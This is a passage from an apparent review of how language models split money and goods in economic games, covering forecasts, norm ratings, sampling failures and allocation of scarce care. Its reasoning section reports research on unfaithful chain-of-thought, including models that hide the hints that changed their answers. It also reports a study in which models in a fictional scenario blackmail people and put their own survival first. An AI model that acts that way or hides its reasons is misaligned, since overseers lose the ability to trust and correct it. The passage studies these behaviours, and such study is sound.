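The standard game alone can't distinguish between the explanations, so the table also includes a version in which the dictator earned the $10 and one in which the recipient gets $3 for each dollar given. The forecasts and ratings are invented for a hypothetical model.

| Version | Forecast of the average gift | Gift rated most appropriate | Gift that makes payoffs equal |
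|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | $3 | $5 | $5 |
| Dictator earned the money | $1 | $2 | $5 |
| Each dollar given becomes $3 | $4 | $5 | $2.50 |

Gifts of $3, $1 and $4 match the model's predictions of what people give. Gifts of $5, $2 and $5 match its norm ratings, and gifts of $5, $5 and $2.50 match a preference for equal payoffs. A model that gives $5 every time is probably just answering "half".

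Real gifts would rarely fit so neatly. Suppose the model gives $5, $3 and $4. On average, these gifts differ by $1.33 from its forecasts, $0.67 from its top-rated gifts, $1.17 from the equalizing gifts and $1 from half. The top-rated gifts are closest, but a researcher would want dozens of versions before relying on differences this small.

Researchers should use the ratings of all the possible gifts, because looking only at the top-rated one can also mislead. Someone who cares about both norms and money may give less than the most appropriate amount. In Krupka and Weber's two games, the equal split was rated most appropriate both times, but the ratings of smaller gifts changed.

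A match between a model's gifts and its forecasts of people's gifts doesn't prove recall, either. On Bicchieri's account, people follow a norm partly because they expect others to, so a norm-follower's gifts should also rise and fall with its forecasts. A model might also base its forecasts on its own inclinations. Conversely, a mismatch doesn't rule out recall, because a model that had memorized the textbook solution would keep everything while correctly forecasting that people give about $3.

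### What GPT-4 expected of human dictators

In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) collected the instructions for 108 dictator games run with people in 12 countries. They showed GPT-4 each set of instructions and asked it to imagine 1,000 people from the country where the game was run and estimate how many would make each choice.

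In the 94 standard games, people gave 30.6% on average, while GPT-4 forecast 42.4%. It overestimated giving in 74 of them. In the 41 games for which the full distribution of choices was available, 34.7% of people gave nothing and 8.5% gave everything, while GPT-4 forecast about 22% for each.

These errors make it unlikely that GPT-4 simply recalled published averages to make its forecasts. Its overestimates also had no significant relationship with a study's citation count or whether the study appeared before or after 2021, when the model's training data ended.

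GPT-4 was better at predicting how behaviour changes. When dictators could also take money, it correctly predicted that fewer of them would give, but it forecast an average gift of 17.6%, whereas people on average took 16.7%. Capraro and colleagues also tested six versions of an all-or-nothing game that differed only in the verb describing the dictator's options. The table shows the share of dictators who chose the generous option, which in the "steal" version meant not stealing.

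| Verb | People | GPT-4's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | 5% | 37% |
| Give | 9% | 33% |
| Donate | 12% | 34% |
| Demand | 15% | 38% |
| Take | 16% | 40% |
| Steal | 30% | 55% |

Except for "boost", GPT-4's forecasts ranked the verbs in the same order as people's choices did, and each was 22 to 26 percentage points too high. Some forecasts are so close together that part of this order may be due to chance, but GPT-4 clearly predicted that "steal" would make people more generous.

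Because the six versions are payoff-equivalent, they would suit a three-way comparison well, but Capraro and colleagues asked only for forecasts.

A model that sincerely tries to act like a typical person will be too generous if it overestimates how generous people are. This may explain why an extra reminder to respond as a human raised ultimatum offers in seven of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested, most of which were already offering more than people did. Polachek and colleagues instead attribute the increase to sensitivity to wording. Researchers should compare a model's choices with its own predictions of what people would do, as well as with real human data.

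### Using a model's play as the forecast

In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) had three small models play 121 two-player games that more than 500 visitors to a Barcelona games festival had played in 2014. They treated the models' choices as predictions of human choices, rather than asking the models for forecasts.

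In these games, two cooperators get 10 points each and two defectors get 5. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets *S* points and the defector gets *T*. The researchers varied *S* from 0 to 10 and *T* from 5 to 15, which covers the prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift and stag hunt, as well as games where cooperating always earns a player more than defecting.

Across the games, Llama 3.1 8B's cooperation rates correlated more closely with people's (0.89) than with the Nash equilibrium (0.78). Qwen 2.5 7B was closer to the equilibrium (0.93) than to people (0.79). Cera Palatsi and colleagues then had Llama play 320 further games that nobody had tried with people, so it couldn't have memorized human results for them. They also published a plan for testing Llama's choices against human ones, but until people play the games, those choices are only predictions.

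How closely Llama matched people depended heavily on the procedure. When it answered with just a letter, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern appeared clearly only after the researchers had Llama reason through prescribed steps and used a second model to discard answers with logical errors.

Llama cooperated most when *S* was at least as large as *T*, meaning that a lone cooperator would not earn less than the other player. The original human study called people who followed this rule "envious", so playing like people did not mean being kind. Without separate predictions from Llama of how people would play, we can't tell whether it was imitating them or applying a similar rule of its own.

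### Asking a model what is appropriate

Krupka and Weber paid people to guess how others would rate an action. Payment gives a model little incentive, but a researcher can still ask it to predict the ratings. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked each model to predict the average rating, from 0 to 9, that Americans would give each of 555 everyday scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church.

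GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the true average ratings than the ratings of any of the 555 human participants. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each did better than at least 96% of the participants. The comparison favoured the models, because they were predicting an average while the participants gave their own views. Still, GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in average ratings, so the model clearly contained a great deal of information about ordinary norms.

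It also made some strange mistakes, such as rating waving to a friend in one's own room at 3.0, while people rated it at 7.7. Strimling and colleagues found that different models tended to make similar errors, so agreement among several models doesn't show that their ratings are right. None of the scenarios involved dividing money. Before using a model's ratings of gifts, a researcher should check them against human ratings of the same gifts.

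The question must also specify who is giving. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* reports ratings for a £10 dictator game in which either a person or a language model divides the money. Participants rated the equal split as the most appropriate choice in both cases. But nearly twice as many gave their highest rating to handing over the whole £10 when the dictator was a language model. If a model gives away more than it rates as appropriate for a person, it may be following a norm for machines.

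### When stated expectations and play disagree

Bauer, Liebich and Kosfeld (2025), in *Can GPT Mimic Human Preferences?*, compared GPT-4 Turbo's choices with its predictions of people's choices in a prisoner's dilemma where the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. The model cooperated more than people do and also overestimated how much people cooperate. Its choices still fitted a formal model of preferences for fairness and efficiency that explains most people's behaviour in similar games.

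The model's expectations of cooperation and its own cooperation are both too high, which fits imitation of an overly optimistic picture of people. But a player who likes fair outcomes would also cooperate more if it expected cooperation in return. The second mover's choices are better evidence for telling these explanations apart, because the second mover has already seen the other player's move and doesn't need to guess it.

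Even when a model is told to imitate someone, its play may not match its forecast. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, asked three models how traits such as age and openness affect the amount that people send in the trust game. They then had the models play the sender as 50 characters with different traits. All three models correctly predicted whether their more open or less open characters would send more. But they misjudged how much of the variation in amounts openness would explain by about 55 percentage points. A gap between forecast and choice therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped imitating people and is acting on a preference of its own.

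An earlier experiment made a similar three-way comparison. *Exploring Value Biases* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-4 for the average amount of something, the ideal amount, and the first number that came to mind. For daily hours of television, GPT-4 gave 3.36 as the average, 1.85 as the ideal and 3.25 as the spontaneous number. For 24 of 36 topics, the spontaneous number differed from the average in the direction of the ideal. Sivaprasad and colleagues take this as evidence that models' answers shift from what is usual towards what is good.

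Judging by the individual answers, GPT-4 may simply have tended to name small numbers. Its spontaneous number was between 2 and 6 for 32 of the 36 topics, including 3.7 for calories eaten in a day, although it had given the average as 2,400. Because the ideal was usually lower than the average, this tendency would often look like a drift towards the ideal. A second test avoids some of this problem by inventing a hobby and supplying the weekly hours 100 people spent on it. The answers there also moved towards whatever the prompt described as good.

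Models can also use information about a norm as if it were a forecast. Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026), in *Exploit or conform?*, had three recent open-weight models advise a user in a snowdrift game, and stated what share of the user's community thought it good to cooperate. Two cooperators earn $2.25 each. A lone cooperator earns $1.50 while the other player earns $3, and two defectors earn nothing. If the other player cooperates with probability *p*, the user can expect

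1.5 + 0.75*p* from cooperating and 3*p* from defecting

so defecting pays better when *p* is above two thirds.

When the prompt didn't say why the community's beliefs mattered, the models generally recommended cooperating less often as approval of cooperation rose. They seem to have treated approval as evidence that the other player would cooperate, so that defecting would be profitable. When the prompt said that the user cared about conforming and being consistent as well as about money, the trend reversed.

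A model that follows norms of its own accord should not have needed this prompting, although an adviser may reasonably assume that a client wants money. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models recommended cooperation at consistently non-zero rates only when the prompt mentioned conformity and did not ask for a publicly stated belief. Klingborg and colleagues suspect that stating a belief gave the models a cheaper way to conform than cooperating. If so, a model's ratings could follow a norm closely even when its choices did not.

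### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

A model's forecasts and choices can also differ because models are bad at producing varied answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate runs. When asked in a single run to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

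Describing was easy in that case because the prompt had stated the percentages. Opinion polls are a harder test. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 survey questions as various fictional Americans, and compared its answers with real polls. The total variation distance between the two was 0.46, where 0 would be a perfect match. The distance fell to 0.22 when GPT-4o instead estimated how Americans would answer.

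A model can put so much probability on one answer that it nearly always gives that answer. Post-training makes this worse. On five simple sampling tasks, the average distance from the requested distribution was 0.20 for Qwen 2.5 7B's base model and 0.54 for its post-trained version. Llama and Mistral models of similar size also did worse after post-training, but by a smaller margin.

Suppose a model forecasts that 40% of people give nothing in a $10 dictator game, 20% give $2 and 40% give $5 (again, invented figures). The forecast average is $2.40. A model that imitated people well would average about that much over many runs, while one that always gave the same answer might give $5. A researcher who compared only the averages would find gifts more than twice as large as the forecast and might wrongly credit the model with a norm or a preference. In Wang and colleagues' $100 game, GPT-4o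 gave $50 every time, like the model that always answered A.

Poor sampling explains why the gifts don't vary, but not why they are half. When Jang and colleagues swapped the percentages for A and B, GPT-4o's fixed answer switched too, which suggests that it tends to choose the most likely option. The most common choice among human dictators is to keep everything, so a model imitating them would probably give half only if it predicted that half was the most common choice. GPT-4's forecasts sometimes implied this. In one reply that Capraro and colleagues reproduce, it predicted that 350 of 1,000 people would split equally and only 200 would keep everything. Researchers should therefore ask a model for the most common gift as well as the average one.

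Researchers could also give the model the forecast percentages and ask it to draw one gift at random. If it still gives $5 every time, its failure to match the forecast in the ordinary game is weak evidence about its motives. Shuffling the order of the options and rephrasing the question can restore some variety. In Jang and colleagues' survey experiment, this reduced the distance between model answers and real polls by 21%.

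Training works better than prompting. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (*Sample What You Say*, 2026) told a small Qwen model to simulate a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, and it assigned heads a probability of 67.8%. They then rewarded the model for outcomes it produced too rarely and penalized it for those it produced too often, which brought the probability of heads down to 4.1%. The model also got better at sampling from kinds of distribution it had not practised on, though large errors remained. Larger models without this training did no better than the small one had before training.

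Researchers could train a model in this way on coins and dice, with no economic games, and then have it play the dictator game under two prompts. One would ask it to act as a randomly chosen participant, and the other would ask for its own choice. If its gifts under the first prompt roughly matched the distribution it forecast, but it still gave half every time under the second, poor sampling would no longer be a good explanation for the even split.

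## The reasons models give for their choices

When asked why they gave half, models readily explain, and many also write out a chain of thought before they choose. Even a plausible reason may have nothing to do with the choice, because a model can learn both to make fair offers and to justify them from the same text.

### Five kinds of reason

The example sentences in the table are invented, but models have written things much like them.

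| Reason | Example | Explanation it seems to support |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | "An equal split is fair to both of us." | Learned norm or preference for equal payoffs |
| Self-interest | "This lets me keep the most." | Concern for its own payoff |
| What people accept | "Most people accept 40%." | Memorized result |
| What theory prescribes | "The rational offer is the smallest possible." | Memorized textbook solution |
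| Pleasing the reader | "You might find a lower offer unfair." | Habit of giving answers that people approve of |

Fairness is the hardest reason to interpret, because people use the word both for what is proper and for what they want. One might expect a model that cared about the recipient to mention what the recipient would otherwise have, but a model could also have learned to write that without caring.

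Cook and colleagues suspect that training on human approval leads models to give up payoffs in order to look fair. A model that does this would probably give fairness as its reason, because an answer that openly seeks approval is less likely to get it. Counting stated reasons would therefore understate how often models choose fair splits to gain approval.

Many answers also give several reasons at once. For example, Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% in two sentences that cited fairness, self-interest, game theory and what people commonly accept.

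### A lesson from the wrong game

Since a rejection would have left Phi 4 with the whole pot, its appeal to what people accept was worse than irrelevant. Suppose the recipient accepts an offer of a share *p* with probability *a*. The proposer's expected share of the pot is

(1 − *p*)*a* in the ultimatum game and 1 − *pa* in Cook and colleagues' dictator game

If people accept 40% offers nine times out of ten and 10% offers three times out of ten, then in the ultimatum game offering 40% earns the proposer 54% of the pot on average, and offering 10% earns 27%. In the dictator game, where the proposer keeps any money the recipient declines, the same offers earn 64% and 97%, and offering nothing earns 100%. A high chance of acceptance therefore lowers the proposer's average earnings from a 40% offer in the dictator game, yet Phi 4 cited it as a reason to make that offer.

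This looks like reasoning remembered from the ultimatum game. The prompt made the mistake easy because it describes offers, acceptance and rejection just as an ultimatum prompt would, and changes only what happens after a rejection. A prompt in which the recipient cannot accept or reject the offer might not produce the mistake.

Gemma 3 made the opposite offer, giving nothing, but it also mistakenly used reasoning from the ultimatum game. It wrote that it was "betting you'll accept something rather than nothing", which is the textbook argument for a tiny offer in that game. The recipient in this game could not reject the offer.

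Cook and colleagues quote these answers as illustrations but don't count how often each reason appears. It is also unclear whether writing the reasons affected the offers. In half of the prompts, they asked for a "rationale" along with the offer. Asking for one changed the average offer in the plain dictator game by at most about 6 percentage points in any of the ten models. The change was less than 1 point in Phi 4, so if the ultimatum lesson influenced Phi 4's offers, it did so whether or not the lesson was written down.

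Asking for a rationale mattered more in a less familiar story. When OLMo 2 advised a user on selling yen to an acquaintance, the request cut the recommended discount from 39% to 17%. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most conversational models towards the textbook choice between gambles, while more than half of the reasoning models hardly changed. Researchers who ask for reasons may therefore be studying different choices from those a model makes when it isn't asked to explain.

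### One offer, many justifications

Cook and colleagues find that a model playing a character usually still favours an equitable split but justifies it from the character's point of view. As the accountant Kathleen, Mistral Small 3.1 weighed risks and benefits and correctly noted that a rejection would leave it with the whole pot. It still defended its 45% offer partly on the grounds that both sides would have "an incentive to accept the offer". So misreading the rules can't fully explain why models cite the risk of rejection.

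If an accountant's prudence and a secretary's warmth both lead to an offer of about half, neither trait is likely to have produced it. Kathleen's answer alone doesn't establish this. In Cook and colleagues' example persona prompt, the user is the recipient, and with that wording Mistral Small 3.1 offered only about 22% on average when it had no character and had to give a rationale. If Kathleen's prompt used the same wording, the character may have raised the offer. Characters had little effect on the offers of six other models, which is better evidence.

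Einwiller and colleagues studied the wording of models' answers in the dictator game more systematically. They let eight models answer freely and counted if-clauses and words that signal a justification, such as "because" and "therefore". They also counted expressions of confidence or doubt, such as "definitely" and "I think". DeepSeek-V3 justified equal splits more than unequal ones, whatever the system prompt. GPT-4.1 mini and the other models offered few justifications.

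Einwiller and colleagues take DeepSeek's more varied language as a sign of deeper reasoning. But the number of times a model writes "because" measures how much it argues, and the argument may have had no effect on the split. DeepSeek also rarely chose an unequal split, so there were few to compare with the equal ones. The counts don't distinguish between kinds of reason either, so an answer that cites bargaining research could score the same as one that mentions the recipient's needs.

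### Thinking before giving

If a model's reasons affect how much it gives, one that reasons at length might give a different amount from one that answers immediately. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models. Each model played the dictator game 100 times with 100 points to divide.

| Without extended reasoning | Average gift | With extended reasoning | Average gift |
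|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | o1 | 42.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 | DeepSeek-R1 | 27.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | The same model with extended thinking | 32.1 |

Every reasoning model gave less than its non-reasoning counterpart. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because the other pairs are separately trained models that may differ in other ways.

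o1 and DeepSeek-R1 reached their averages in different ways. o1 gave nothing in 16% of its runs. Its average of 42 and standard deviation of 18.3 match what 16 gifts of nothing and 84 gifts of 50 would produce, so it seems to have usually split evenly and occasionally given the textbook answer of nothing. DeepSeek-R1's gifts had a standard deviation of only 4.2, so it gave close to 28 almost every time. The human average in Engel's meta-analysis is also 28. R1 may have been recalling that figure, but a compromise between half and nothing would produce similar gifts.

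Li and Shirado also varied how much GPT-4o reasoned in a four-player public goods game. Each player could keep 100 points or contribute them to a fund that was doubled and shared equally, so a player who contributed lost 50 points and gave each of the others 50. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of runs when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it had to write 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again also cut contributions by more than half.

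In one five-step run, GPT-4o's last step was to consider uncertainty and protect its own interests. The prompt hadn't told it to earn as many points as possible, so it supplied that goal while reasoning. Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback makes models' quick answers cooperative, while reasoning techniques carry over a competitive outlook from programs built to win at poker. The link to poker is speculative, and a simpler possibility is that a longer answer gives a model more chance to recall the textbook solution. Either way, a firm preference for equal payoffs should have survived, because thinking longer doesn't change the payoffs of each choice.

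More reasoning doesn't always make models less generous. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, OpenAI's o3-mini contributed an average of 9.3 of its 20 tokens to a shared fund at its low reasoning setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although contributions at the high setting varied widely. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that reasoning made models more honest in situations where honesty had drawbacks.

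Reasoning can also change how much a model's choice depends on the way a game is described. When Dong and colleagues asked models to think step by step in their payoff-equivalent games, the average distance between predictions fitted under different descriptions fell by 12.6%. However, it rose by 21.3% in the ultimatum game and by 2.4% in the dictator game, though the measure is too coarse for the 2.4% rise to mean much.

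The models used fairness language in 88.8% of their reasoning in the ultimatum game. In one description the model split a research grant with a collaborator, and in another it split the advance for a co-authored book. Ideas about what a collaborator deserves could easily differ between the two. Dong and colleagues think reasoning sometimes amplifies such differences, as we would expect if models work out what is appropriate in each setting. But about a fifth of the explanations in the dictator game never mentioned the sum to be divided, so some of this reasoning had little to do with the payoffs.

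### Whether the reasoning reveals the cause

Researchers call a model's written reasoning faithful when it reflects what led to the answer. A common test adds a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the professor, its reasoning has left out a cause. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) both found that models frequently switch answers without mentioning the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives an example in which the hint changes the answer while the reasoning stays nearly the same.

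The reasons a model gives for its choice in the dictator game could leave out a cause in the same way. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, would probably not mention that it gave more because the prompt called the currency "BTC".

Models often acknowledge what influenced them. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), models had to choose between two groups of people, sometimes after reading information meant to sway them. In most of the sampled cases where they favoured the smaller group, the models wrote in their reasoning that this information had shaped the decision. Faithfulness varies greatly between models. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study by Young of 12 open-weight models whose faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Training methods predicted the score better than model size did. These experiments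 didn't involve dividing money, so they don't show how often a model's stated reason in a dictator game is the real one.

Something can influence a model's reasoning without being mentioned in it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) collected reasoning that a small DeepSeek model had written under the influence of a hint it never mentioned. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, supplied the opening part of this reasoning, and let it continue. The more of the old reasoning they supplied, the more often the model arrived at the hinted answer. The hint had apparently biased many small steps in the reasoning. A remembered result could likewise bias a model's reasoning about fairness without being mentioned.

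Some choices seem to form before the reasoning starts. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal activity whether it would use a software tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered that activity, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning then often justified the new decision.

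In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) did something similar with the dictator game. They shifted the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 7B in a direction associated with altruistic answers, and its average gift rose from $15 to $55 out of $100. The word "kind", which had almost never appeared in its justifications, now appeared about once per answer. A model's stated reason and its gift can therefore change together because something else causes both changes.

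A model's reasons and choices don't always change by the same amount. In another of Sun and Zhang's games, the model had earlier cost the other player $100 and could now pay compensation. At the strongest setting, a second model rated the answers three times as high for altruism, but the compensation rose by only half.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the opposite view, that a model reaches its decision by writing the rationale. It reports that models' rationales in repeated games change systematically with the conditions of play, and argues that justifications invented afterwards would not need to. But an invented justification also has to fit the conditions to be plausible, so the pattern is consistent with both views. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the rationales and check whether the choices change too.

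### Editing the reason

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports such an experiment. The researchers stopped a model partway through its reasoning, inserted a sentence favouring its second most likely action, and made it choose immediately. When the action the model would otherwise have chosen had a probability below 70%, the inserted sentence changed the choice every time. When the probability was at least 95%, the sentence still changed the choice in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed it in only 9.6% of cases.

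Written reasoning can change a choice, but that doesn't show that the model's own reasons had been doing so. Interrupting the reasoning can also affect the choice, whatever the reasoning says. In *Why2Speak* (2026), cutting a model's reasoning short changed many of its decisions about whether to intervene, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler changed even more. After allowing for this, the content of the reasoning had a modest but reliable influence.

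Macar and colleagues studied four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the models sometimes resort to blackmail and write that their own survival comes first. The researchers deleted the sentence about survival and had the model continue from that point, repeating this until the idea no longer came back. Blackmail remained about as likely as before. Sentences that planned the threat had more effect. The stated selfish motive seems to have had almost no influence on the decision, and a model's stated concern for the recipient in an economic game could have just as little.

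In the same study, inserting handwritten sentences to discourage blackmail had little effect, which seems to conflict with the belief-action experiment. The results probably differ because Macar's models could keep reasoning after the insertion and ignore or overrule it, while the models in the belief-action experiment had to choose immediately. Replacement sentences that the model itself had produced worked much better and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

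Another approach is to change the fact a model's reasoning relies on, without editing the reasoning itself. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small models questions such as which of several films had a director who died later. Each model picked a film and named something missing from the profile of a film it had ruled out, such as the director's date of death. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. In the main experiment, the odds of switching to the rejected film were 3.57 times as high as after an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

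The effect wasn't statistically significant in a second set of models, so the evidence is mixed. Almost a third of the specific complaints were also false, because the supposedly missing fact was already in the profile. Like Phi 4's stated concern about rejection, these reasons didn't fit the text the model was given.

Both methods would work for the dictator game. A researcher could let Phi 4 write its rationale, stop it before it names an amount, and delete the claim about commonly accepted offers. Phi 4 would then continue from the edited text, and the researcher would discard any continuation that mentioned acceptance again. If the offers stayed near 40%, writing that reason down probably didn't produce them. As a control, the researcher should delete an unimportant sentence in the same way.

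Phi 4 might still be relying on the ultimatum lesson without writing it down, so the researcher should also change the facts of the game. The table shows how to do this for each kind of reason, starting from a game in which the model has $100 and the recipient has nothing.

| Stated reason | Change to the game | What should happen if the reason matters |
|---|---|---|
| People accept offers of about 40% | The recipient cannot reject the offer | The gift falls |
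| Equal shares are fair | The recipient already has $100 | The gift falls to $0 |
| Keeping everything earns the most | The giver gets back $2 for each dollar given | The gift rises to $100 |
| Theory prescribes the smallest offer | The same $2 return | The gift rises to $100 if the model applies the theory, and stays near $0 if it only remembers the answer |
| The reader would dislike a low offer | Software records the amount and nobody reads the answer | The gift falls, if the model believes this |

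A model might be given $100 to share with a recipient who already has $100. If it writes "equal shares are fair" but gives away $50, it ends up with $50 and the recipient with $150, so its stated reason is a poor guide to its choice, even if it sounds sincere. If it gives nothing, both end up with $100 and the choice matches the stated reason, but this doesn't show whether the model is following a norm or acting on a preference.

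## Fair division in realistic tasks

A language model may have to divide hospital treatment, meeting times or a budget as part of ordinary work. These tasks don't look like economic experiments, so a model is less likely to answer by recalling one. They also show more directly what a model would do if people relied on it to allocate things. Memory can still play a part, since much has been written about who should get scarce organs.

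Studies of allocation cover three situations that researchers often treat as one.

| Who shares | Example | Who pays if the model is generous |
|---|---|---|
| The model and someone else | Swapping items with another player | The model, if it can lose anything |
| Two or more other people | Choosing which patient gets a kidney | Whoever gets less |
| The model's user and a stranger | Haggling over a price for the user | The user |

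A task resembles a dictator game only when the model divides something between itself and someone else. A model that divides things between other people gives up nothing, so its choices can show how it weighs their interests but not that it would sacrifice anything for them. When a model acts for a user, generosity to a stranger may mean that it is serving the user badly.

### Everyday stories built around a game

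In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, an early attempt at realistic tests, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) had crowdworkers and a version of GPT-3 write everyday scenarios with the same structure as the dictator game, the ultimatum game, the prisoner's dilemma or a game about punishing someone who breaks an agreement. The writers also had to explain why each scenario had the right structure. For a prisoner's dilemma, they had to say why both players would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, why each would still gain by defecting, and why that gain would come at the other's expense.

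Raters accepted only 29% of the dictator and ultimatum scenarios that GPT-3 wrote and 34% of its prisoner's dilemmas. Acceptance was also weak evidence that a scenario had the right structure, because in the worst case 85% of the prisoner's dilemmas that lacked that structure passed the check.

Chan and colleagues also had to change the rules of the ultimatum game, because they struggled to find convincing everyday reasons why a rejection should cost the proposer anything. In their version, the proposer keeps the money after a rejection and only the responder loses out, so responders can no longer punish a low offer by rejecting it.

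A scenario's story can also reveal the expected answer. In one dictator scenario that Chan and colleagues chose as a good fit, Charles is wealthy and wants to help his old friend Jeremy, who is in financial trouble. A model that has Charles share generously may only be finishing the story. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by starting from an allocation task and stating what each item is worth to each person.

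### Dividing goods between other people

Goods are harder to divide fairly than money, because people value them differently. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave four models problems that people had answered in a 2007 study. In one, three people must share three items and 5 units of money, and each person values the items as follows.

| Person | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
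|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| B | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| C | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If A gets item 1, B gets item 2 and C gets item 3, their shares are worth 45, 40 and 45. Adding the money to B's share makes all three equally well off, but C would still rather have item 1. Giving the money to C instead removes C's envy, because C's share is then worth 50, the same as item 1. The result is less equal, at 45, 40 and 50.

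When asked which division was fairest, 55.1% of people proposed the equal one and 12.7% the envy-free one. GPT-4o proposed the equal division in 8 of 100 runs and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B never did.

Some of these models failed to propose equal divisions only because they had trouble finding them. In a problem without money, 32.6% of people proposed the only division that left everyone equally well off. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 runs, and the other models never did. Yet when Hosseini and Khanna listed several divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the equal one more than 80% of the time. The models' explanations suggest that they had been giving items one by one to whoever valued them highly, which rarely leads to equality. The dictator game doesn't reveal this difficulty because halving $100 is easy.

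Gemini and Llama rarely picked the equal division even when they could choose it from a list, so difficulty in finding it can't explain their choices. When the prompt didn't ask for fairness, the models tended to choose the division with the largest total value.

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied a longer task. Twenty models each assigned a series of questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller models, and the researchers counted every assignment as a benefit to the recipient, like paid work. The equality score is 1 if all the recipients get the same number of questions, and 0.5 if half of them share the questions equally and the rest get none. The 20 models averaged about 0.5, well below the 0.82 for random assignment.

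Shi and colleagues conclude that most models put productivity before equality, but the inequality sometimes raised returns very little. Grok 4 scored 0.62 for equality but earned a return of only 34.9, compared with 33.8 for random assignment and 122 for a simple rule that favoured the best performers. A model could also reasonably see the questions as work to get done rather than as something the recipients want. Fairness was still part of the task, since the models saw an inequality score after each round.

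### Scarce care and housing

Several studies of how models allocate scarce medical care do not mention fairness in the instructions. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked 12 models which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Only Patient B had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking. The models could choose Patient A, Patient B or a random draw.

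In the human study that the researchers adapted, 67.6% of people chose Patient A, 3.2% chose Patient B and the rest wanted a draw. Models chose Patient A only 9.4% of the time with extended reasoning and 24.7% without it, and most of them chose the draw almost every time. Models and people gave nearly the same average rating of the patient's responsibility for such behaviour (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5), so the models weren't excusing Patient B. In the main experiment, a question about fairness followed the choice, but the models still preferred the draw when asked only about the allocation.

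A norm that patients with equal medical claims should have equal chances explains the draw, as would a preference that values equal chances for their own sake. A preference over final outcomes doesn't readily explain it, because one patient gets the kidney and the other doesn't, whether the model holds a draw or picks a patient itself. The models clearly weren't reproducing the most common human answer, though they may have learned the principle of equal chances from writing on medical ethics.

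Models' preference for a draw depends on the details of the case. In an earlier study by the same three researchers and John Dickerson, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), models rarely chose to flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to their newer scenario, where the two patients are identical apart from past behaviour.

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 cases about rare diseases. They removed all mention of ethical values from the text and asked only for a choice between A and B. When one option stood for justice, meaning fair use of scarce resources, the models chose it 57% to 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

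Most of the justice choices fell under "equal resource distribution" rather than priority for the sickest. But this category includes whether a very expensive treatment takes up too much of a budget. Choosing equal distribution can therefore mean denying one patient a costly drug, which has little in common with dividing a sum in half.

The choices also varied with who was making the decision. In three GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that respected the patient's autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did. Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias, but justice was at stake almost exclusively in the committee cases, so the alternatives to autonomy differed too. A better test would change only the decision-maker.

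Some models show no settled principle. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used records from St. Louis to ask models which of two homeless households should get scarce long-term housing. The prompt mentioned household need but not fairness. They built rankings from the answers, and these differed between runs of the same model, between models, and from the official vulnerability scores. On ten pairs of households that ordinary people had also judged, the models' choices were broadly similar to people's. But a model whose ranking of the same households changes between runs isn't acting on a stable preference about whom to help.

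### When the model gets a share

Hosseini and Khanna posed one of their problems in two forms, with the model as an outsider in the first and a recipient in the second. The models' answers changed with the role, while people answered much the same way in both. In further tests, the models sometimes favoured themselves and sometimes gave up value for others.

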